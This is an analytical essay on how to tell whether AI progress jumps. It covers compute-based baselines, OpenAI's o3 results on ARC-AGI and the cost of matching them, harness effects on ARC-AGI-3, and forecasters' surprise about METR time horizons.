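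A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from small models, they found that those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. They attribute most of the gap to innovations whose benefits grow with scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 7.9 times more efficient than the older LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. On the chart, such an innovation makes the line steeper instead of moving it up. If the method is already in use, the first company to apply it in a much larger training run will get a result above the old line without having invented anything new.

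The rate also depends on the reference model. In one of their extrapolations, the efficiency of successive Transformers grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM and by zero relative to an ordinary Transformer. (Their experiments were tiny by industry standards, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the exact factors may not hold.)

### The size of Claude Mythos Preview

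Outsiders cannot confidently place Claude Mythos Preview on a compute chart, because they have only indirect evidence of its training compute. One piece of evidence is that Anthropic charges $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), five times the price of its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Todd takes this as some evidence that Mythos Preview is about five times larger. Mowshowitz makes a similar guess, and judges that the model does not break the trend after allowing for its size and the time that had passed.

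Pre-training compute depends on both the model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), and the amount of training text. It is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the text. With the same amount of text, a model five times larger uses five times the compute. If Anthropic increased the text in proportion, which is the standard advice for getting the most from a training budget, the larger model used 25 times the compute. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count toward compute. A model's price also depends on how scarce the company's chips are and what customers will pay.

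Whether Mythos Preview exceeds the prediction depends on how much more training compute it used than Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. A reading of Anthropic's chart in the discussion under Ryan Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) puts Mythos Preview 8.4 points above Opus 4.6. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth roughly the same as a point on the public one, two months of algorithmic progress should add 1.2 points. A fivefold increase in compute should add another 6.3, leaving 0.9 points unexplained, which is well within the error of any such score. A 25-fold increase should add 12.6, which would put Mythos Preview more than 5 points below the prediction. If Anthropic used no more compute than for Opus 4.6, about 7 points remain unexplained.

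Training compute can also be estimated from the chips used. Greenblatt first guessed that Anthropic had trained the model with about 10^27 operations, and later lowered this to about 5 × 10^26. The revised figure assumes that Anthropic used a third of an Amazon data centre with about 500,000 chips for three months, at 30 percent of the chips' maximum speed. A commenter who assumed about 300,000 of the same chips and 40 percent of maximum speed got 1.3 × 10^27. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but the resulting estimates differ by a factor of about 2.5, or 3.6 index points.

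Neither total would be unusual for the industry. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. xAI released that model in July 2025. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest run would have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 operations by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A run of 10^27 operations would be close to that trend, and one of 5 × 10^26 would be no larger than Grok 4's.

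It could still have been a big step for Anthropic. According to Simon Willison, the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its leading model in February 2025, was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Going from below 10^26 to 10^27 operations in fourteen months would be more than a tenfold increase, compared with about sixfold on the industry's trend. Explaining the scores by compute would then fit Naam's reading of them, in which Anthropic caught up with companies that had been ahead. But most of that increase could have come before Opus 4.6, whose compute is also unknown.

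Not everyone accepts that size is the main explanation. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that neither greater pre-training scale nor a research breakthrough was the primary cause. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, but keeps the details secret. Size and research may not be separable here. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that GPT-4.5 was also very large, and that OpenAI followed it with a smaller model, which led to headlines about the end of scaling. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worked out how to train a model of this size usefully, and that the renewed ability to gain from size is effectively a trend break of its own. If a gain requires both a bigger run and a new technique, it can't be accurately described as the sum of separate contributions from compute and algorithms.

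### What counts as training compute

Companies often do not report their training compute, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how its researchers estimate it. Even if companies did report it, they would have to decide what to count. The usual formula, six times parameters times tokens, estimates pre-training compute. This estimate was a good approximation of total training compute while most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training.

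Reasoning models made the approximation worse. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers are increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months. A chart based on the old formula, which omits post-training, would show no change in compute, so any benefit from the hundredfold increase would look like a departure from the line. Including post-training in the total only partly solves this. The total would double, which predicts a gain of 2.7 points at the slope from the Llama models, but that slope describes pre-training and may not apply to reinforcement learning.

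Distillation causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with about 3 percent of its training compute. Leaving out BERT's compute makes DistilBERT look like a great algorithmic advance. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their analysis for this reason. Outsiders can't always do so, since a company need not disclose that a larger unreleased model produced training data for the one it sells. There is also no agreed rule for how much of the larger model's compute to count toward the smaller one's total.

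### Effective compute

Many researchers combine compute and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor *A*. If better algorithms make training ten times as efficient, 10^26 operations count as 10^27. Effective compute is convenient for describing progress, but using it can make a discontinuity impossible by definition.

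The trouble is that people rarely observe *A* directly and usually take it to be whatever improvement compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the growth in output that measured inputs leave unexplained, which economists use to estimate technological progress. If one calculates *A* from each new model's own score, every model lies exactly on the line, however large its jump. The invented model's 5.2 unexplained points become an efficiency gain of 3.8 times, and an unexplained leap of 50 points would become a gain of about 360,000 times.

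Fixing the growth of *A* in advance avoids this, but can turn the compute baseline back into a time baseline. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, and rounds the result down to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, its logarithm is a straight-line function of the date, so using this average instead of a model's actual compute is equivalent to plotting scores against time. The compute baseline adds information only when *F* is the model's actual compute and *A* comes from evidence other than the model's score.

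A developer could obtain such evidence before a big run by training small models with the old and new recipes and comparing how much compute each needs. The developer could then write down the large model's expected score and later compare it with the actual score. However, findings by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some improvements help much more at large scale than at small scale. The large model could therefore beat the forecast because of an innovation that was already tested in the small models but had less effect there.

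## Inference compute as a hidden input: OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

A reasoning model's score depends on both its training compute and its inference compute, the computing power it uses to answer each question. Whoever runs the test can raise inference compute without changing the model. A chart that plots scores against dates or training compute leaves out inference compute, so a score that took a thousand attempts per question looks the same as one that took a single attempt. A well-documented case is OpenAI's o3, which in December 2024 far outscored the company's earlier models on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

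The computer scientist François Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually one to four, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid in every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell cites an estimate, based on some of the easier puzzles, that people average about 85 percent.

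Commercial models run on their makers' servers, so testing a model reveals the puzzles to its maker. The organisers therefore keep 100 puzzles fully private for entries that run offline, and test commercial models on a separate semi-private set of 100. A further 800 puzzles are public.

### The same model with more attempts

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports an unreleased version of o3's results on the semi-private test at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. The model made six separate attempts, or samples, at each puzzle in one run and 1,024 in the other. As Mitchell understands it, the most common answer among the samples then counted as the model's answer.

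| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens in the whole run | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

The larger run used about 172 times as much compute. Its samples were no longer than the smaller run's, so the extra compute went into more attempts.

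A 172-fold increase in compute is about 7.4 doublings, and the score rose by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, a single attempt per puzzle would have scored about 72 percent. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had scored 32 percent at its high setting. Going from 32 to 75.7 percent at the same rate would take more than a hundred million times the compute. The extra samples therefore explain the rise from 75.7 to 87.5 percent, but not the rise from o1's 32 percent to 75.7.

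### What the two runs cost

ARC Prize has twice changed its estimate of what the same runs cost. The tested version of o3 was never on sale, so ARC Prize had to multiply the number of tokens it used by another model's price per token. The original figure of about $20 per puzzle matches o1's price. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, in March 2025 and to o3-pro's in December 2025.

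| Price used | Per million tokens | 6 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro | about $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The choice of price affects whether o3 qualified for the public leaderboard. Entrants could spend at most $10,000 on 500 puzzles, 400 of them public and 100 semi-private. With six samples per puzzle, o3 used 144.5 million tokens on all 500. That comes to about $8,700 at the o1 price, $11,600 at the o3-pro price and $87,000 at the o1-pro price. ARC Prize accepted the run in 2024, but the run would be over the limit at the o3-pro price, which ARC Prize uses now.

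The "pro" prices may also be too high for estimating o3's cost. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, relays a report that o1 pro generates several answers in parallel and returns the most common one. If its price per token covers those hidden answers, ARC Prize counted some of the cost twice, because o3's token total already includes every sample.

### Chollet's case for a step change

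Chollet called o3's result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities", partly because earlier progress had been slow. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, a gain of 1.25 points a year. About seven months after GPT-4o, o3 scored 75.7 percent. By the years-of-progress formula, that is a jump of about 56 years, far above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

He also argued that the older approach could not have produced the result: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." In his view, an ordinary language model stores a vast number of small programs and retrieves whichever one fits the prompt. A puzzle with an unfamiliar rule requires combining these programs in a new way, which he thought o3 could do but an ordinary model could not. He thought o3 probably did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning while another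 model rated how promising they were.

The scores support him on training compute, since GPT-4 was a much bigger training run than GPT-3 and scored only 2 percent. They are weaker evidence about inference compute, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered without extended reasoning. The best entries in ARC Prize's 2024 competition, which reached about 55 percent, all used language models in some way. According to Mitchell, their methods included generating many candidate answers or short programs for each puzzle and choosing among them. Several also trained the model further on similar puzzles, so extra inference compute does not account for the whole 55 percent. But people could clearly get more than GPT-4o's 5 percent out of a language model in 2024.

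The size of the jump depends heavily on the earlier result chosen as the baseline. Most of the scores below come from a list by ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, which Lambert reproduces.

| Starting point | Score | o3's lead with 6 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 71 points |
| o1-preview | 21% | 55 points |
| o1, high setting | 32% | 44 points |
| o1 pro | about 50% | about 26 points |
| Best entries in the 2024 competition | about 55% | about 21 points |
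| Ensemble of cheap competition entries | 81% | 5 points behind |

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o, and the company's best score rose 16 points over that period. At that rate, o3 was about ten months ahead of the trend instead of 56 years. Including o1 pro, which came out two weeks before the o3 announcement, reduces the jump to a little over three months.

The comparison with the ensemble, which combined many inexpensive entries, most weakens the case that o3 was a break in what computers could do. The ensemble scored higher than o3 with six samples, and only 6.5 points lower than o3 with 1,024. The competition entries were scored on the fully private test, which has different puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little. Chollet could reply that people had built those entries specifically for his puzzles, whereas o3 was a general model. That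 is a good reason to compare o3 with GPT-4o and o1, but it limits the claim of a break to general-purpose models.

o3 had also had some special preparation. OpenAI trained the tested version on 300 of the 400 puzzles in the public training set. Competitors may use these puzzles too, but Knoop's list marks only o3 as "tuned", so the comparison with GPT-4o and o1 may not be like for like. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, and could not tell how much of the score came from it.

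Lambert doubts Chollet's explanation as well. He sees no evidence that o3 ran a search and thinks the simplest account is that OpenAI scaled up the method behind o1 and took a majority vote over the samples. If he is right, the break with the GPT models came with o1, and o3 was an early point on the faster trend of reasoning models.

### Separating a better model from a bigger budget

A chart of score against cost per puzzle can show whether a higher score came from a better model or a larger budget. The cost axis is usually logarithmic, and each model appears as a curve because users can run it with different numbers of samples or lengths of reasoning. Spending more on the same model moves the result along its curve, while a better model has a different curve, with a higher score at the same cost.

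Let *S*(*c*) be the score that a model reaches at cost *c*. If the old model ran at cost *c*₁ and the new one at cost *c*₂, the gain splits into two parts:

*S*ₙₑw(*c*₂) − *S*ₒₗd(*c*₁) = [*S*ₒₗd(*c*₂) − *S*ₒₗd(*c*₁)] + [*S*ₙₑw(*c*₂) − *S*ₒₗd(*c*₂)]

The first bracket is what the old model would have gained from the larger budget. The second is how far the curve shifts at a fixed cost, and only this part of the gain is due to the new model.

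Results from late 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, provide an example. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq wrapped the same model in a program that repeatedly checks and revises its answers, which raised the score to 54 percent and the cost to $31. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of cost, these two results imply a gain of 4.4 points per doubling. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent at $2.20, which is 6.6 points above Gemini 3 Pro. But at $2.20, Gemini would score 37.3 percent by this estimate, so almost the whole lead disappears at equal cost. The estimate is rough because two points cannot show the shape of a curve, and Poetiq's result reflects a different method as well as more spending.

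For o3, the older curve is the problem. Knoop's list has no costs, so it doesn't show where o1 belongs on the horizontal axis. The best substitute is o1 pro, if it really is o1 with several parallel answers. Lambert thinks that o3's six-sample run used a similar arrangement. The rise from o1 to o3 would then divide as follows:

| Step | Gain | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (32%) to o1 pro (about 50%) | about 18 points | More inference compute |
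| o1 pro to o3 with 6 samples (75.7%) | about 26 points | New model, including its training on ARC puzzles |
| 6 to 1,024 samples (87.5%) | 11.8 points | More inference compute |

On this reading, more than half of the 55.5 points came from inference compute. The new model still accounts for a large gain, but a much smaller one than the headline comparison of 5 percent with 87.5 percent suggests.

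Even the 26 points are uncertain, because extra inference compute raises scores more in the middle of the scale than near the top. If o1 pro used about six samples per answer, its 18 points came from 2.6 doublings, or 7 points per doubling. The 1.6 points per doubling comes from a range where o3 had already solved most of the puzzles and further samples could help only with the rest. So the calculation of a hundred million times as much compute shows that o3's shallow curve doesn't extend down to o1's score, but inference compute could still have contributed a lot at lower scores. If o3's six-sample run used ten times as much compute as o1 pro, the extra compute would account for 23 of the 26 points at 7 points per doubling. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without knowing how many tokens o1 pro used.

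Curves flatten partly because models use extra compute on puzzles they could already solve. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe this flattening as typical of reasoning models.

Systems can also be compared at a fixed cost only if their cost ranges overlap. At the o3-pro price, one o3 sample costs about $4.50. The winner of the 2025 competition spent $0.20 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, and there is no o3 result at that price. It is easier to compare o3 with people, because ARC Prize paid them roughly $5 per puzzle, enough for one o3 sample. With one sample, o3 would have scored about 72 percent if the trend between the two runs extends that far down, compared with an estimated human average of 85 percent.

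### The version that OpenAI released

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025, four months after the announcement, was not the one ARC Prize had tested. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released model had less inference compute available, was tuned for chat and other products, and had not been trained directly on ARC puzzles.

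o3 scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium effort. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because too many answers were missing. The model tended to finish easier puzzles first, so the 37 were not typical of the whole set. Depending on the 63 missing answers, the score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30 to 93 percent.

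Among models the public could use, the released o3's 53 percent was only about 3 points above o1 pro, so the jump of December 2024 is nearly absent from that series. The preview's extra score can't be attributed entirely to inference compute, because the two versions also differed in their training.

In April, ARC Prize tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI had released together. On ARC-AGI-1, o4-mini scored 42 percent at medium effort, about the same as o3 at low effort. ARC Prize gives the costs of these runs only for ARC-AGI-2, where o4-mini cost $0.23 per puzzle and o3 cost $1.22 at the same settings. Judging by those costs, the smaller model reached about the same ARC-AGI-1 score for roughly a fifth of the price, an improvement that a chart of the highest scores would not show.

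### How far the price of the same score has fallen

The price of matching the o3 preview fell quickly. The figures for Gemini come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), whose author had to guess the cost of Deep Think. The figures for the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
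|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 87.5% | about $44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The cost of scoring about 75 percent on ARC-AGI fell by a factor of 54 in eleven months. The cost of scoring at least 87.5 percent fell by a factor of about 100 in the same period, and by a factor of about 230,000 by July 2026. That last factor would be 1.7 million if the o1-pro price were used as the starting point.

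These factors are so large partly because o3's score rose slowly with spending. At $44 per puzzle, the o3 preview would have scored about 77 percent, so Deep Think was 11 points better at equal cost. Because o3 needed about a hundred times the budget to gain 11 points, the same shift is also roughly a hundredfold saving. The improvement therefore looks moderate when measured in points but very large when measured in dollars.

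Some of the fall may come from models having learned the format of the test. ARC Prize noticed Gemini 3 Deep Think using the benchmark's correct colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. The organisation believes this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, but does not know by how much.

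### Newer models on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the released o3 scored under 3 percent on it at both low and medium effort. By July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 61.4 percent at $0.04 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. Three other teams also passed 85 percent. Competition entries run offline under strict limits on computing power. If the limits were similar in both years, most of that 67-point gain came from a shift of the curve, not from larger budgets.

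ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51 percent at launch to 7.78 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the March-to-July rate, the best score would have reached that level roughly two years later.

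However, the software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. Two such settings had already tripled the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent in the verified test and 95.35 percent with their software, a gain of 82 points without a new model. A chart of the best public-game score with any software would therefore show a jump before GPT-6 Astra existed.

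By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and 70.3 percent with the standard software, according to Faisal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 percent. Since the models' ranking depends on the software too, anyone claiming a jump on ARC-AGI-3 has to compare scores from the same software, just as anyone claiming a jump for o3 has to compare scores at the same budget.

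Holding the budget fixed is also harder for games than for puzzles, because the total cost of a game depends partly on how well the model plays. With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent for $26,098 at maximum effort. More reasoning before each move let the model finish in fewer moves, which saved more money than the extra reasoning cost. For the o3 runs, OpenAI chose the number of samples in advance, so the cost was an input to the test.

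## Using forecasters' surprise as the criterion

An analyst who uses a trend line or a compute line has to choose the baseline. Another option is to take the baseline from forecasts made in advance. On this criterion, a result is a discontinuity if informed forecasters gave a low probability to a result at least that extreme. Forecasters can allow for things that past scores don't show, such as a new data centre or a rumour about an unreleased model. They can also be wrong about the trend, and then a result that follows the trend will surprise them.

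### From a forecast to a number

The criterion requires a probability distribution, not just a best guess. For an actual result *y*, let *F*(*y*) be the probability that forecasters gave to a result of *y* or less. The outcome's percentile is 100 × *F*(*y*). The probability they gave to a higher result is *p* = 1 − *F*(*y*), and the surprisal is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A *p* of 50 percent gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of *p* adds another bit. For an unexpectedly low result, one uses *F*(*y*) in place of *p*.

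On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* asked how long the longest 50 percent time horizon measured by METR would be by the end of the year. At one point, apparently early in 2026, the prices implied these figures:

| Result | Probability of exceeding it | Percentile | Surprisal |
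|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 86% | 14th | 0.2 bits |
| 20 hours | 53% | 47th | 0.9 bits |
| 24 hours | 34% | 66th | 1.6 bits |
| 40 hours | 14% | 86th | 2.8 bits |
| 50 hours | 5% | 95th | 4.3 bits |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the surprisal is 2.8 bits. A METR employee had also recorded a forecast early in the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Under that forecast, the same result has a surprisal of 2.3 bits.

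A surprisal of 2.8 bits is hardly remarkable. If forecasters are well calibrated, results to which they gave a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time, so a surprisal of *s* bits or more occurs with probability 2^(−*s*). One of at least 2.8 bits should therefore occur about once in seven forecasts. A threshold of 5 bits would still produce one false alarm in 32 forecasts, so someone who follows a hundred benchmarks should expect about three "discontinuities" even if nothing unusual is happening.

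Percentiles have a practical advantage over gaps in points or years because they don't depend on units. A 40-hour horizon is at the same percentile of a forecast whether it is measured in hours or doublings.

### Surprise and departure from trend

Surprise and departure from trend often go together, but each can occur without the other.

| | People largely expected it | People largely did not expect it |
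|---|---|---|
| **On trend** | No large effect of AI on GDP or employment by October 2026 | Growth of METR's time horizon during 2026 |
| **Far above trend** | First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Ceramic superconductors, 1986–87 |

The upper left case comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores 18 months of forecasts. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly predicted that the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

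The time horizon is in the upper right because it kept to its recent exponential trend and still exceeded most forecasts. Steady exponential growth always surprises people who extrapolate in straight lines. Suppose a horizon goes from 2 hours to 4, and someone adds another 2 hours to predict 6. The actual result is 8. They then predict 12 and see 16, then predict 24 and see 32. Every result is a third higher than the forecast, although the growth rate never changes. Todd admits to making a version of this mistake by not fully appreciating that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent.

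The transatlantic flight was 351 years ahead of trend, but it would not have surprised people who followed the news. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for it, and several teams openly prepared to compete after the First World War (Grace, 2020). Similarly, if an AI company announces or leaks a much stronger model before anyone can test it, the model can be far ahead of trend without surprising forecasters when it is released.

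Superconductors are the clearest case of a jump accompanied by surprise, though the surprise came a year earlier. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a material that superconducted at around that temperature and, unexpectedly, was a ceramic. According to Grace, this was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons, and AI Impacts puts it only 26 years ahead of trend. The 140-year jump came from a similar material in 1987, when physicists already knew that ceramics could superconduct.

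AI Impacts intended to record how far people had anticipated the historical jumps it studied. Its researchers set up headings for evidence of anticipation, clear reasons people might have seen a jump coming, and a guess at how many years ahead major governments saw it coming. They appear to have left these mostly blank, and the published findings include no count of anticipated jumps. The researchers also noted whether they, or whoever suggested a case, had expected to find a discontinuity. Those notes reflect which inventions had a reputation for abruptness when the study began, rather than what people expected when the inventions appeared.

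The individual histories are more informative but don't always give a clear answer. The second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866, was 1,335 years ahead of trend, even though an earlier cable had worked for about a month in 1858. Anyone who remembered the 1858 cable knew that such a cable was possible. But the public had lost confidence in the scheme, and the entrepreneur Cyrus Field took years to raise money for another attempt. The second cable probably surprised much of the public but not Field.

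### The 2026 forecast for METR's time horizon

A better-documented case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the participants as experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included two questions about METR's 80 percent time horizon. This is the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, and it is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

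| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR published an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That put the record at roughly the level the panel had expected for 31 December.

On the question the panel answered, this was a small surprise. The median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters were above 3.1 hours, so the typical member of either group thought the record would probably reach that length by the end of the year. The surprisal is therefore less than 1 bit. While Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* was still open, traders gave 86 percent to a 3-hour horizon at 80 percent reliability during 2026, which implies a surprisal of only 0.2 bits.

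The surprising part was the date, and the panel did not forecast a probability for 8 May. If a panelist gave the record a 55 percent chance of reaching 3.1 hours by the end of the year, and thought it equally likely to do so on any day until it did, the chance of its happening in the first 18 of the 255 days is 1 − 0.45^(18/255), or roughly 5.5 percent, for a surprisal of 4.2 bits. Someone who expected gradual growth would have given a lower chance. However, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the survey opened, so panelists had a good reason to expect a new record soon. Those who answered in the last three days could have looked up METR's result.

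The panel's medians are also low compared with the recent trend. A rise from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate for the period since 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons*, by early 2026 the newer data showed growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace the record would reach 7.5 hours by the end of December. Caution was reasonable, because *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. But by the figures Faisal relays, the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months in November.

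The experts' two answers also don't fit together well. If the horizon kept growing at the rate implied by their forecast for December, it would reach 8 hours around September 2027, but their median date was 2030. Perhaps they expected a slowdown, or perhaps people give more conservative answers when asked for a date. Whether an 8-hour horizon in 2027 would surprise the median expert therefore depends on which answer is used.

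Errors in METR's measurements affect this comparison less than they affect the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the estimated human working times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure for Mythos Preview anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The same error would also shift the earlier record, so the doubling from 1.5 to 3.1 hours is more certain than either figure. The panel was also forecasting METR's published estimate, not the true value.

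### Whose surprise counts

Before METR published its result, Todd estimated the 80 percent horizon of Mythos Preview from Anthropic's capability index, which correlates well with METR's results. His estimate was about 6 hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, about half that. The result came months earlier than the median panelist expected, but it fell short of Todd's estimate and so made an acceleration look less likely.

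Todd's later scoring found large differences between groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts and outcomes:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
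| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | About $65 billion |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average of each group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Calling the company leaders "a little too optimistic" may be generous. Todd suggests it would have been wise to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to eighteen, up to three times as long. Judged against their own forecasts, the leaders would have to call the period a disappointment and superforecasters would have to call it a run of positive surprises.

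Whether an outcome counts as a discontinuity can depend on whose forecasts are used. In an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI outcomes that later occurred, and domain experts gave 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki. These probabilities correspond to 3.4 and 2.0 bits of surprise. With a threshold of 3 bits, a typical outcome would be a discontinuity according to the superforecasters' forecasts but not the experts'.

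AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and Todd now considers the 7 percent estimate badly wrong. Under that estimate, the result had a surprisal of at least 3.8 bits, and more if one counts that it came over a year before the deadline.

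Forecasters also learn, which changes the baseline even within a single group. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, twice as much as experts' did. The superforecasters, who had underestimated progress most, were by then slightly ahead of the experts on METR's time horizon. The METR employee who gave a median of 24 hours early in 2026 thought the forecast much too conservative only a month later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

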